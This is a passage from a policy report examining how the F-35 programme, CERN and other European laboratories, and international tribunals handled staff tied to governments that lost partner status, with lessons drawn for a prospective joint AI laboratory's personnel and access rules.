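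Officials gave two different reasons for grounding the six pilots. One told CNN that the decision was purely about safety, since pilots worried about their future might not concentrate. The Air Force temporarily grounds its own pilots after a divorce or a death in the family for the same reason. But two officials told Seligman, who broke the story in *Foreign Policy*, that Canterbury had also barred the pilots from the "vault", the secure area for classified material. One of them said the general's main worry was that the pilots, who now had a departure date, might use their remaining weeks to steal something like an instruction manual. The second account is more convincing, because the risk of distraction in flight doesn't explain why the pilots were barred from the vault.

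Canterbury's worry applies to any long notice period. An AI laboratory that copied CERN's withdrawal clause would have staff who knew for a year or more that they would lose access.

At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, Turkish mechanics continued their course. A spokeswoman told Defense News (*Here's why training for Turkish F-35 maintainers will proceed*) that they used only training devices and saw nothing above "for official use only", which is restricted but not classified. They were due to graduate on 24 and 27 July, and their Turkish supervisors were to leave on 29 July. Eglin and Luke had 42 Turkish trainees between them. Shanahan's staff had calculated that 28 could finish before the deadline and the other 14 would go home partway through, although the halt at Luke may have reduced the number able to finish.

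Turkey received its first S-400 components on 12 July, and on 17 July the White House announced Turkey's removal from the programme. In *Trump administration kicks Turkish pilots out after removing Turkey* (2019), the Washington Examiner reported that Lord said about twenty Turks at the Joint Program Office would lose access to its premises, and that the Air Force was telling the pilots and mechanics "as we speak". AIN (2019) reported that the office staff were locked out by the next day. This was two weeks earlier than the date Shanahan's list had set.

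In *U.S. Begins Process of 'Unwinding' Turkey From F-35 Program* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2019), Lord presented the decision as a joint one, describing the other partners as "aligned" with the United States in suspending Turkey and starting its formal removal. The Turkish government called the step unilateral. The United States owned the bases and issued the passes, so it could have enforced its decision even if the partners had disagreed.

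### Why it could happen so fast

The Turkish personnel worked for the Turkish state, so no one in the programme had to dismiss them. In a joint laboratory, their equivalents would be seconded staff or visiting students. Lord spoke of them being reassigned, which was a decision for the Turkish government.

*Joint Strike Fighter Program* (U.S. Department of State, 2014) shows how the programme treated people on loan. It is the agreement under which the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Australia tested the F-35 together. Turkey did not sign it but belonged to the main agreements on developing and producing the aircraft, so its officers' terms may have differed in detail. Each government filed its people's security clearances through its embassy. People on loan took daily orders from a supervisor in the joint team, but only their own government could discipline them. The team would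 withdraw anyone who seriously broke the security rules and leave any punishment to that person's employer.

He also had nowhere to appeal. The four governments agreed to settle disputes by talking to each other, not through any national court or international tribunal. An officer on these terms who lost his pass had no contract with the programme to enforce. The woman on loan from a defence institute in the five-state example would be in much the same position, though a tribunal might protect the engineer's job.

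Turkish workers kept making parts for the secret aircraft long after the last Turkish trainee had gone home. The Pentagon had been looking for other suppliers for months before the letter, and Lord expected to finish moving the work by March 2020. She put the engineering cost of the move at 500 to 600 million dollars, as Marine Corps Times reported. But Newdick writes that most of the Turkish contracts ran out only by 2022.

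The programme removed Turkish trainees and office staff within eight weeks but kept using Turkish parts for longer, because at first it could not build the aircraft without them. Greater suspicion of the staff does not explain the difference, since the factories were in the country receiving the S-400. The leading researchers at an AI laboratory would be more like the parts than the trainees, because they would be hard to replace. If a departed member had supplied the only people who understood part of the training system, the laboratory would find it hard to lock them out in eight weeks, however worried it was.

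### What they already knew

At her June press conference Lord said, "The Turks have no critical documentation that we are concerned about." She said the Pentagon controlled what anyone downloaded from its computers and had shared only what was appropriate. Her claim is credible for files, since her department could check its own records. But she was also speaking to reassure the public about an aircraft that several other governments were buying. On the same day, Canterbury was closing the vault at Luke because, according to Seligman, he thought it still held something worth taking.

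Her statement did not cover what people remembered. Two of the six pilots at Luke were instructors, who knew the aircraft well enough to teach others to fly it. The mechanics at Eglin had learned much less secret information. There is no public record of how much the twenty people in the programme office knew about plans, costs or faults. Engineers in Turkey had built fuselage sections and cockpit displays, and that experience would be useful for the Kaan, the stealth fighter Turkey has since been developing on its own account.

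Sending people home does not erase knowledge of this kind, and it places them wholly under the authority of the government that caused the worry. Under the 2014 agreement, any classified information shown to a person on loan counted as given to his government, and a government that withdrew could keep what it had received but still had to protect it. People on loan could not normally keep classified papers, and saw them only in working hours and when a task required it. These limits applied from the first day to the staff of every partner, including those on good terms with Washington. They probably protected more than the removal did, because they restricted what a person could learn in the first place.

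Late removal would protect an AI laboratory less than it protected the F-35 programme at Luke Air Force Base. A pilot cannot build an F-35 from remembering how it handles, but a researcher who remembers how a laboratory trained its best model might be able to repeat much of the work elsewhere, given enough computers.

### Whether anyone looked at individuals

There is no sign that anyone assessed the Turkish personnel individually. CNN reported that Canterbury acted without evidence that they threatened the aircraft or American personnel, or even that they would be unable to concentrate. The Pentagon distinguished between groups by what they could see. The pilots lost access first because they used classified manuals, the office staff followed in July, and the mechanics at Eglin kept access to their classrooms almost until the end. This was more precise than a rule based on nationality alone,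 but it involved no judgment about any individual.

The published measures covered people whom Turkey had sent, so the rule was based on affiliation rather than citizenship. The distinction made little practical difference at Luke and Eglin, because everyone affected was both a Turkish citizen and in Turkish service. It would have mattered for a Turkish engineer employed by an American contractor, but no such case appears in the accounts of 2019.

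It is also unclear whether anyone tried to stay. Reporters asked on 17 July whether any of the Turks had requested asylum, as some Turkish officers at NATO had done after the failed coup of 2016, but the officials would not comment. Lord said that all the students and instructor pilots had firm plans to leave, but this did not cover the twenty people in the programme office. An officer who feared his own government might have been the least likely to pass it secrets, but the deadline applied to him too.

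No leak by any of these sixty people has become public. That is weak evidence in favour of the removal, because there might also have been no leak if none of them had ever meant to take anything, or if the download controls had worked. A theft might also have gone undetected, or the Pentagon might have kept it secret. No similar group of Turks stayed in the programme for comparison. Turkey also remained a NATO ally throughout and had good reason to protect its chances of getting the aircraft later, so the case is of little use for predicting how staff would behave if their state had become an open enemy.

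The case is better evidence on feasibility, because it shows that a programme can remove all of one partner's loaned staff in weeks without stopping work. Lockheed Martin, the main manufacturer, said in July 2019 that it was still on course to deliver 131 aircraft that year.

### The talks on Turkey's return

American officials left open the possibility of Turkey's return from the start. Lord kept calling its status a "suspension", and in August 2019 Mark Esper, by then Secretary of Defense, said Washington would consider readmission if the S-400 went "completely out of the country", as Host reported in *US leaves limited opportunity for Turkey to return to F-35 programme*. Later that year, Congress passed a law that forbids selling Turkey the F-35 or letting it rejoin the programme while it has the S-400. The law also requires a formal certification to Congress and a waiting period before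 any transfer. The United States imposed separate sanctions in 2020.

President Erdogan campaigned against the ban through 2025 and 2026, and found Donald Trump receptive. When they met in Ankara on 7 July 2026, Trump signalled that he leaned towards readmission, according to Axios in *Trump signals openness to selling Turkey F-35 fighter jets* (2026). Later that month Akar, who had received Shanahan's letter in 2019 and now chaired the Turkish parliament's defence committee, was in Washington to lobby for Turkey's return. But eighteen members of Congress opposed readmission in a letter published by Rep. Lieu's office, citing testimony by Secretary of State Marco Rubio that the law did not allow it under present circumstances.

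On 30 November 2026 Turkey's defence minister, Yaşar Güler, asked at the Pentagon for Turkey to rejoin the programme and receive all 100 aircraft on the original contract terms. *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses* (Holland and Pamuk, 2026) reported that Trump announced the next day that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" the S-400s. The State Department said that its position on Turkey's eligibility had not changed, and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to verify before any sale that the missiles had gone. By 4 December neither government had named a country that would take the missiles.

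The two sides are also discussing six F-35s in American storage, which *US Reaffirms Conditions for Turkey's F-35 Jet Transfer* (Manuel, 2026) describes as the aircraft once used for pilot training. Turkey would presumably need to train pilots again before it could fly the jets, seven years after Canterbury grounded the last group. Buying aircraft would not by itself restore Turkey's posts in the programme office, which would depend on its readmission as a partner. The conditions announced so far concern missiles, aircraft and sanctions, and do not address whether Turkish officers would return to the office or who would vet them if they did.

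## Russian and Belarusian scientists at CERN and other European laboratories after 2022

CERN is the clearest example of a rule based on affiliation rather than nationality. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, CERN's member governments cut ties with Russian and Belarusian institutes, but stated in writing that Russians who worked for anyone else could stay. The choice between nationality and employer therefore determined whether a Russian physicist could keep working at CERN, whereas it made no difference to the Turkish officers under the Pentagon's rule for the F-35 programme.

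Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members today and only two countries that ever left, Yugoslavia in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain later rejoined. As an observer, Russia could attend Council sessions, and its institutes took part in experiments under a cooperation agreement. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' written notice. The Council could therefore let the agreement expire without using the expulsion clause in CERN's Convention.

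### Four decisions and two expiry dates

The CERN Council first acted at an emergency session on 8 March 2022. Its resolution, published in *Two hundred and sixth session of the Council* (2022), condemned the invasion but also acknowledged the many Russians at CERN who rejected it. The Council took harder measures over the next 21 months. Its *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) sets out those taken in spring 2022, and its *Two-hundred-and-fourteenth session of the Council* (2023) records the final decision.

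| Date | Event | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | Council suspends Russia's observer status and rules out new collaborations | Those already at CERN carry on |
| 25 March 2022 | Council stops new contracts of association for people from Russian and Belarusian institutes, and halts joint events and committee work | No newcomers can join |
| 16 June 2022 | Council announces that it intends to end the agreements when they expire | Those at CERN have at least two years to find another employer |
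| 15 December 2023 | Council votes to end both agreements | CERN writes to Russian participants three days later |
| 27 June 2024 | Agreement with Belarus ends | Staff of Belarusian institutes lose their place |
| 30 November 2024 | Agreement with Russia ends | Staff of Russian institutes lose theirs |

CERN's affiliated users hold contracts of association, under which CERN hosts researchers employed by outside institutes. The Council stopped new contracts first, which reduced the number of people it would later have to remove.

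Under the resolution of December 2023, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024), the measures "do not affect the relationship with scientists of Russian nationality affiliated with other institutes". CERN (2023) extended the same assurance to Belarusians in its own announcement. The exclusion therefore depended on a scientist's institution rather than nationality, and it applied even to a French citizen on the staff of a Moscow institute.

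The Council does not publish its votes, but Meduza's *Concerning CERN*, first published by the science outlet T-invariant, reports that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained on the final resolution. The June 2022 resolution needed two-thirds of all 23 members. If the final one did too, it required 16 votes, and with six abstentions it could have received at most 17, so the clearest affiliation rule on record may have passed with one vote to spare.

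### Who had to leave

Counts of the people affected range from about 90 to well over 1,000 because they measure different things at different dates. In March 2022 an Associated Press report, carried by Courthouse News, linked nearly 7 per cent of CERN's 18,000-odd researchers to Russian institutions, or roughly 1,250 people. In June CERN said there were more than 1,000 at about 30 institutes in Russia and Belarus, according to Research Professional News' *Concern scientists who criticised invasion could face prison*. Only about 200 of them lived near Geneva, and the others took part from elsewhere.

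Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) also gives a prewar figure of about 1,000 people. But several hundred of them worked for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory in Dubna, Russia, which kept a separate agreement with CERN. By mid-2024 the two expiring agreements affected just over 400 people, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. Leaving out JINR probably explains much of the fall from 1,000. The rest would be people who moved on during the two years when nobody from their institutes could replace them.

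The end of the agreement also threatened the residence rights of those who lived near Geneva. A contract of association requires a home institute with which CERN has relations, so these contracts ended when CERN ended its relations with Russian institutes. Without that connection to CERN, the holders lost their visas. The letter of December 2023 told Russian participants that any agreement running past 30 November 2024 would end automatically on that date. It acknowledged that their families might suffer and directed them to the User Support Office.

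In the five-state example, separate authorities decide on work, access and residence. At CERN, a single vote decided all three for affiliated users because all three depended on one contract. A joint laboratory's rules could avoid this by letting a user's residence permit remain valid for some months after the contract ends.

Returning to Russia was dangerous for some scientists. Hundreds of Russian physicists who worked with CERN had signed an open letter against the invasion, and a Russian law of March 2022 set prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "fake" news about the army. Allen Caldwell, the spokesperson for one of CERN's experiments, said in June 2022 that colleagues were already trying to find European employers for the people affected. CERN declined to comment on this at the time.

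By late 2024 CERN was more open about helping Russian scientists stay. Joachim Mnich, its research director, told Physics Today that the laboratory had identified "a few dozen scientists" who could not return to Russia or had personal reasons not to. It also gave priority to people it needed to run the accelerator or the experiments. About 90 scientists found posts with institutes in Europe or the United States and could stay. A much smaller number were still looking.

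It is hard to say what share of those at risk the 90 represent. They equal nearly half of the 200 who lived near Geneva in 2022, but the true share was probably higher because the 200 included JINR employees, who turned out not to need a new employer.

CERN decided case by case which scientists to help, based on the danger they faced at home and their usefulness to the accelerator. Nobody seems to have asked whether they might leak anything. A physicist who moved from an employer in Moscow to one in Hamburg still had his passport, his relatives in Russia and everything he knew, and did the same work. An affiliation rule removes an employer's hold over a researcher but leaves every other means of pressure in place.

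Younger scientists fared worse than senior ones. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, though CERN let them keep access to its data for a year to finish their theses, and Mnich said it would consider extending this. One Russian scientist told T-invariant that he and others had spent two years trying to persuade CERN to admit new young users and had failed. Students also seldom had the reputations and contacts that could get senior physicists a job in Europe.

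### Handing over the work

Scientists from Russian institutes helped to design, build and run ATLAS, one of the big detectors on CERN's main accelerator, and analysed its data. Before they left, the ATLAS collaboration moved their tasks and know-how to its other institutes. The Institute of Nuclear Physics in Novosibirsk still had six researchers at CERN in the first half of 2024. It said it was handing its work to colleagues from CERN's member states and expected to finish by November.

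Mnich's "personal feeling" was that the handover had succeeded in most cases, though he allowed that science might suffer in some. He was responsible for the programme, so he is not a neutral judge. The CERN Council's *Two hundred and twenty-eighth session of the Council* (2026) provides some support for his view, since it records that the member states congratulated the laboratory on an excellent year of data-taking. CERN and its partners also had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, as well as equipment worth 50 million francs that Russia had promised for upgrades.

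Scientists who went back to Russian institutes would remain authors on the experiments' publications for a year, like anyone else who leaves a CERN collaboration. But in spring 2023 the experiments had stopped printing the names of Russian institutes in their author lists.

Russian users at CERN had 29 months to hand over their work, between the announcement of June 2022 and the day their agreement ended. Long notice helps a handover, but it also gives leavers more time to copy things, which worried General Canterbury at Luke Air Force Base. A laboratory with secret models could give long notice only if it also restricted each leaver's access, so that an engineer could spend the final months explaining a system to colleagues without being able to download it.

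### The Dubna exception

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) dates from 1956, two years after CERN's founding treaty came into force, and was once nicknamed the "Soviet CERN". Legally, it is an intergovernmental organisation like CERN. Physics Today gives it 16 member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia, and JINR's *Unity of strong science* (2024) says it employs people from 33 countries. But Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS who works for France's national research centre, pointed to public records showing that nearly 80 per cent of JINR's budget and 93 per cent of its employees come from Russia.

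In a second resolution of June 2022, also titled *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), CERN's member states noted that the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) was an intergovernmental body and that Russia provided most of its funding. They put off deciding whether to renew their agreement with JINR, which ran until 27 January 2025 and would then renew automatically for another five years.

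The CERN Council's *Two-hundred-and-seventeenth session of the Council* (2024) records that in June 2024 the member states let CERN's agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Russia renew. T-invariant's sources said that 13 of the 23 members had voted to end it, three short of the required two-thirds, and that a vote in March had failed in the same way when Germany abstained. Swissinfo found that only Hungary had clearly opposed excluding the institute and that many others had abstained. Because the agreement renewed by default, abstaining had the same effect as voting to keep it. The founders of a joint AI laboratory could reverse this default by making cooperation agreements lapse unless members vote to continue them.

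Director-General Fabiola Gianotti (2024) told CERN staff in *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session* that the Council had kept the limits it imposed in March 2022. *Report from CERN* (Mnich, 2024) lists them. People from JINR could stay in the experiments they already belonged to, but CERN would admit no new people from the institute, so their number could only fall. CERN would also start no new projects or joint events with JINR, and neither body would sit on the other's scientific committees.

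Two weeks before the vote, Borys Grynyov, who represented Ukraine on the CERN Council, alleged in The Times that cooperation with JINR gave Moscow "a backdoor through which Russian spies are able to access the very latest advances". CERN's press office replied that the laboratory was peaceful and transparent. CERN spokesman Arnaud Marsollier later said that relations with JINR were by then only symbolic.

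Neither side proved much. Grynyov knew JINR well after more than two decades as Ukraine's representative there, but he also spoke for a country at war with Russia, and the press reports of his charge mention no specific spy or stolen result. CERN's answer has some force, because a spy gains little from a laboratory that publishes its findings, but CERN did not address his other point, that some of the research at Dubna also has military uses. "Symbolic" was also an odd word for the relationship. In November 2024 JINR said that 180 of its employees were working for CERN and that it had delivered new parts for one of the detectors, though it had reason to make the link sound important.

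On 13 June 2024, a week before the vote, Russian President Vladimir Putin visited Dubna with Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, for a meeting about technologies that Russia needed. The visit made the critics' case easier to argue. Hryn'ova wrote to a CERN mailing list that it showed JINR working in the interests of Russia's military industry. In September JINR's Scientific Council cited the visit as evidence of how well the Russian state looked after the institute.

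Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre for nuclear science in Moscow, forbade his staff to take posts at JINR in order to stay at CERN. The ban also covered staff at subordinate or affiliated institutes and universities, most of which employ scientists in CERN's field. Kovalchuk was pleased that they had to leave Geneva: "It's basically a gift for us to get these people back." So although CERN allowed an exception for JINR staff, the scientists' employer at home decided whether they could use it. A joint laboratory that relies on affiliated users would have the same weakness.

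Little has changed since, as far as the public record shows. The agreement with Russia has no successor, and the summary of the Council's June 2026 session lists no item on Russia or JINR. Under the five-year rule, JINR's agreement runs until January 2030. The institute has meanwhile found other partners, including Japan's high-energy physics laboratory, KEK, which signed a cooperation agreement in Dubna in February 2026, according to the institute's newspaper, *Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress* (2026). In March, JINR's member states set up a working group to revise its charter (JINR, 2026). The revision might alter the international status on which the exception rests.

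### The argument among physicists

Ukrainian scientists and their supporters focused their case on institutions. Several Russian institutes had publicly backed the war, and in March 2022 the Council had strongly condemned their statements. Hryn'ova said the question was whether to keep cooperating with institutes that support the war and do military or dual-use work. She counted at least 78 Russian institutes that collaborate with JINR and are under American, European, Japanese or other sanctions for procuring goods for the Russian military. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with Moscow, partly at the US National Science Foundation, also wanted a boycott of JINR. He expected scientific ties to resume after the war, but he thought the Cold War was a poor precedent because the current conflict was "a hot war".

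The Science4Peace Forum, which the German physicist Hannes Jung and others founded in spring 2022, took the opposite view. Its members pointed to CERN's history of working across hostile borders, including a formal link with the Soviet Union from 1967, and wanted CERN to keep at least its ties with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna. Sasha Glazov, a physicist in Hamburg who grew up in Dubna, worried that young scientists shut out of CERN might turn to China or work for the Russian military.

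The two sides were partly talking about different things. The Ukrainian argument concerns what institutes do, and an affiliation rule fits it well because it spares Russians who have left those institutes. Glazov was describing what happens to people afterwards, and Kovalchuk's remark about a gift suggests that his concern had some basis. But nobody has published figures on how many of those who returned went into military work, so the extent of the harm is unknown. It would probably be greater for an AI laboratory because of what its researchers would remember.

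### A sanction more than a security measure

The Council's stated reasons were moral and political. Its resolutions cite aggression, loss of life in Ukraine and CERN's values, but not spying or theft. In June 2022, Gianotti said that the decision confirmed "strong condemnation" of the invasion "while leaving the door ajar" for later cooperation, according to Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*. The timetable also suggests that CERN did not fear theft, since it let the affected scientists keep their passes for another 29 months and gave a hundred departing students a further year with the data.

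DESY, Germany's national accelerator laboratory in Hamburg and Zeuthen, moved much faster. Its directors announced their rule on 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after the invasion. DESY's *Measures in response to Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2022) applies to all employees and members of Russian and Belarusian institutions "regardless of nationality". DESY would not offer them new contracts or invite them as guests, and it suspended their access to its computers and data.

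DESY cut off computer access, which looks like a security measure. It also suspended joint publications, including papers already written, and told its staff to stay away from conferences with speakers from Russian institutes. These last two steps protect no secrets and make sense only as a boycott. DESY and CERN excluded the same kind of people and differed mainly in how long they let them stay.

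Neither laboratory's experience can therefore show whether an affiliation rule prevents leaks. CERN had few secrets and was not trying to protect them, so the absence of any known theft by the 90 who stayed is almost no evidence of how such people would behave in a laboratory with valuable code.

CERN's experience is more useful on practical matters. A laboratory can cut ties with a state's institutions and keep working with its citizens, and many colleagues will accept the distinction as fair. Those citizens will need new employers, so the remaining members' institutes could agree in advance to take over the contracts of affiliated users from a departed member, instead of leaving physicists to find new posts through friends, as happened at CERN. Even after they changed employer, a secret laboratory would still need to ask each person about relatives, debts and contacts at home, which CERN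 had no reason to do.

We can also learn little about international officials from CERN, because almost all the people who left were visitors paid by other organizations. The Council of Europe is a better example because it had Russians on its own staff when it expelled Russia in March 2022.

### Laboratories that Russia partly owns

The CERN Council could let an agreement expire. Other European laboratories had a harder problem, because Russia part-owned them and did not intend to leave.

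European XFEL is an X-ray laser in tunnels that run from DESY's campus in Hamburg. Russia paid 27 per cent of its construction costs and remains a shareholder. In 2024 the laboratory's spokesman, Bernd Ebeling, said in T-invariant's *Non-free laser on free electrons* that EU sanctions prevented people from Russian organisations from coming to do experiments, while Russians who worked at institutions outside Russia continued as before. Russia was still contributing to the running costs, but its share had fallen to about 17 per cent because the laboratory had begun to take each country's use of the laser into account when it set contributions.

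An exemption for people employed elsewhere is of little use to researchers who have left a Russian institute and not found a new one. Egor Pritotsky worked on optical computing at a Russian institute and was preparing an application to use the European XFEL laser. He had an online meeting with the facility about it on 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion. He then signed the scientists' open letter against the war and left Russia with his family in early March, and his institute dismissed him within a day. In 2024 he was teaching in the United Arab Emirates and looking for a way back into research. The rule no longer covered him, because he had left the Russian institute, but he had no new institute through which to apply.

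FAIR, an accelerator centre under construction in Darmstadt, has a Russian shareholder too, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom. According to FAIR, independent lawyers found no ground for excluding Rosatom under international or company law. So Rosatom kept its shares, while FAIR cancelled its contracts with Russian suppliers under EU sanctions and ordered replacement parts, mostly in Europe.

Russia remains a member of the ITER fusion reactor project and has kept its staff and orders there. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, which summarises Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026), reports that Russia holds a 9.1 per cent share and that Russian engineers work on the site beside European ones. ITER also has an agreement with Kovalchuk's Kurchatov Institute to exchange scientific information and jointly supervise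 doctoral students. This gives the institute its own access to ITER, although it would not let its staff use Dubna to gain access to CERN.

Members of the European Parliament asked in 2025 how the EU might end Russia's participation in ITER. Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, replied that the EU could not exclude Russia because a member can leave only by its own choice. The campaign site Leave Russia records the exchange in *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*. The Ukrainian outlet European Pravda complained in *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) that Russia had even strengthened its role as a supplier of critical parts.

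Jørgensen is right about the missing expulsion clause, but it can't be the whole explanation. FAIR could not expel its Russian shareholder either, and it still stopped buying from Russian firms. European XFEL kept Russia as an owner but turned its scientists away. Unlike them, ITER had an explicit exemption in the EU sanctions, as Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* reported. Russia was a key supplier of parts for the reactor, including the superconducting material for its magnets. FAIR could find what it needed in Europe, but ITER, like the F-35 programme with its Turkish parts, kept working with a partner it could not quickly replace.

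## Tribunal rulings on staff who lost their government's support

The visitors who lost their places at CERN were not its employees, so they had no job to defend before a tribunal. International officials are employees, and several have sued their organisations after a government turned against them. Their cases show what an organisation may lawfully do when a member state wants an official removed.

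The simplest case is Rosescu's. He was a Romanian at the IAEA whose government opposed extending his contract. He complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which had ruled for Duberg and his UNESCO colleagues in 1955. According to comments that United Nations lawyers sent to the International Court of Justice in 1985, the judges found that the IAEA's Director General had made a decision and then changed it to comply with a member state's wishes, although the change did nothing for the agency.

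The order of events made this easy to prove. If the Director General had consulted Romania before deciding, the judges would have had no earlier decision to compare with the later one. Most employers under pressure will leave less evidence, as the United Nations did a few years later in the case of Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official.

### Yakimetz: paid, promoted and locked out

Yakimetz returned to the United Nations in New York as a translator in December 1977, on the Soviet government's recommendation and a five-year contract. In 1981 he moved to an office that planned UN programmes. Its head, Assistant Secretary-General Hansen, was so pleased with Yakimetz that in autumn 1982 he asked the Soviet mission about extending the contract by two years. The mission replied that "for technical reasons" it was easier to extend by one year at a time. The new contract ran to 26 December 1983 and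 described Yakimetz as on secondment from the Soviet government.

Yakimetz later told the UN Administrative Tribunal that his mission had agreed only in order to hold the post for another Russian. He said the mission told him in January 1983 to take a holiday in Moscow and help prepare his replacement. He applied for asylum in the United States on 9 February and resigned from his positions in the Soviet government the next day.

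The United Nations put him on special leave with full pay from 1 March, and on 11 March the Secretary-General barred him from its premises. The ban lasted until his contract ended more than nine months later. In the meantime his department gave him important assignments and its highest performance rating, and the organisation promoted him. Nobody told him why he was barred. In 1985 the Secretary-General's lawyers explained that he had been at the centre of a controversy between two member states and that his presence might have disrupted the Secretariat.

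The ban is the closest parallel in these cases to a laboratory cutting off an engineer's access while keeping him on the payroll. Yakimetz did not ask the tribunal to rule on the ban, so the judgment does not settle whether such bans are lawful.

In December 1982 the General Assembly decided that staff with five years of good service on fixed-term contracts should receive "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. Yakimetz asked for this consideration in late 1983, after the personnel office, which had not consulted Hansen, told him that his contract would not be extended. Louis-Pascal Nègre, the Assistant Secretary-General for personnel, replied on 21 December that Yakimetz, unlike most staff, was on secondment and could expect no renewal "without the involvement of all the parties originally concerned". A senior aide to the Secretary-General told the New York Times that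 an extension had needed Soviet consent, which the Soviets had refused.

The tribunal rejected Yakimetz's claim in June 1984, in Judgement 333. The judges held that he had no expectation of renewal, which would have obliged the United Nations to keep employing him, because the staff rules excluded it for fixed-term contracts and because extending a secondment needed the lending government's consent. He did have a right to fair consideration, which obliged the United Nations only to weigh his case properly before refusing. The judges inferred that he had received it, mainly because Nègre had written that the Secretary-General had given "careful consideration" to the issues Yakimetz raised. They also criticised the Secretary-General for not telling Yakimetz plainly that his case had been considered.

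### The International Court divides

A committee of UN member states then asked the International Court of Justice to review the judgment. The United Nations Juridical Yearbook's *Decisions and advisory opinions of international tribunals* (1987) summarises the Court's opinion of 27 May 1987. The Court held unanimously that the tribunal had addressed whether any legal obstacle prevented Yakimetz's further employment. By eleven votes to three, it held that the tribunal had made no error of law relating to the UN Charter.

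The majority did not think it was their job to retry the case. The Assembly had set no procedure for considering staff, so the tribunal could accept the Secretary-General's statement that he had considered Yakimetz, without asking when or how. They added that ability and integrity, though "paramount" under the Charter, are not the only considerations in employment. They acknowledged that the tribunal could have read the officials' statements as evidence that the lack of Soviet consent had counted for more than the Secretary-General admitted. Judge Ago, who voted with the majority, wrote in his separate opinion (Ago, 1987) that Judgement 333 lacked the clarity he had found in the tribunal's other work.

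The dissenters thought the letters proved that nobody had considered Yakimetz for a career appointment. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sir Robert Jennings* (1987), the British judge went through them one by one. Nègre had answered a request for consideration by explaining why Yakimetz's secondment ruled it out. Officials evidently believed in 1983 that they could not lawfully hire him without Moscow's agreement. The Secretary-General's lawyers accepted that he could have done so only when the case reached the tribunal, where they claimed that he had considered the appointment. Jennings objected that a tribunal serves no purpose if it accepts an administrator's assurance, given after the event, that he followed the law.

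Judge Schwebel, an American, also cited Yakimetz's ban from the building. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (1987), he asked how the Secretary-General could have been fairly considering Yakimetz for a permanent post while thinking that his eating lunch in the cafeteria might be disruptive. Yakimetz had also applied again in January 1984, after the Secretary-General's spokesman said that any application from him would receive every consideration, but nobody replied.

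The dissenters' reading of the letters is hard to rebut, and the majority mostly avoided the question by deferring to the tribunal. Jennings accepted, however, that the Secretary-General could have considered the case properly and still refused Yakimetz the job.

### What a secondment does to a job

A secondment is an agreement between the lending government, the receiving organisation and the employee. In the Higgins case of 1964, the UN tribunal held that the organisations involved could not change the terms of a secondment on their own. A government that refuses to extend a secondment is therefore using a right it has under the agreement, and an organisation that lets the secondment end is not taking instructions from that government.

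It is harder to say whether the organisation may then hire the same person directly. The Soviet government said the United Nations could not do this with Yakimetz, and one of the tribunal's three members agreed that even a career appointment needed Soviet consent. The United States argued the opposite in the pleadings, published as the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333*. It argued that the secondment ended when Yakimetz resigned from Soviet service, because he gave up his right to return, and that the United Nations had not implicitly promised not to hire him afterwards. The Secretary-General eventually conceded that he had been free to offer Yakimetz a new post.

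The United Nations had offered Yakimetz a secondment in 1977, but the contract he signed did not mention one and listed no special conditions. The United States argued that no valid secondment could therefore have existed.

Three Chinese staff, Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, raised the issue again in the United Nations Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482*. They asked for reinstatement, arguing that the Secretary-General should have kept them on after 31 January 1990. Their contracts also described them as on secondment. The argument for deferring to Beijing was partly practical, since its delegates were the main users of the Chinese-language services and needed to trust the people who interpreted their speeches. In its judgment of 25 May 1990, summarised in the United Nations legal yearbook, the tribunal held that the duty to consider fixed-term staff for career appointments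 extended to people on secondment. The organisation still had to consider whether it wanted to employ them, whatever their government had decided about the secondment.

The terms of a loan can matter more to an employee's status than whether it is called a "secondment". The United Nations' *UNDT/2025/041* (2025) concerned an employee of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, who was on loan to the UN's environment programme and wanted a long-term appointment there. The judge held that he was a member of the Secretariat's staff during the loan, based on the agreement between the two bodies and his letters of appointment. A laboratory could ask governments to lend weapons researchers on such terms, though they might refuse.

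If the woman on loan from a defence institute in the five-state example resigned from the institute and asked to stay, the laboratory could hire her directly, and under a rule like the Assembly's it would have to consider doing so. But her break with her government could become an argument against hiring her. In Judgement 333, the tribunal cited the view of some delegates in 1953 that staff who cut ties with their home country no longer qualified for UN employment. The International Court noted that the Assembly had never adopted this view in a resolution. A laboratory that wants its staff to resist pressure from home should expressly reject this view.

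### Bustani and pressure from other members

The objection to José Bustani came from a government other than his own. Bustani, a Brazilian, was Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. In May 2000 the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation for a second four-year term, due to end in May 2005. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, accusing him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale.

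The United States put a motion of no confidence in Bustani to the OPCW's Executive Council in March. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed and eighteen abstained, so it fell short of the required two-thirds. The United States then called a special session of all member states, which dismissed him with immediate effect on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

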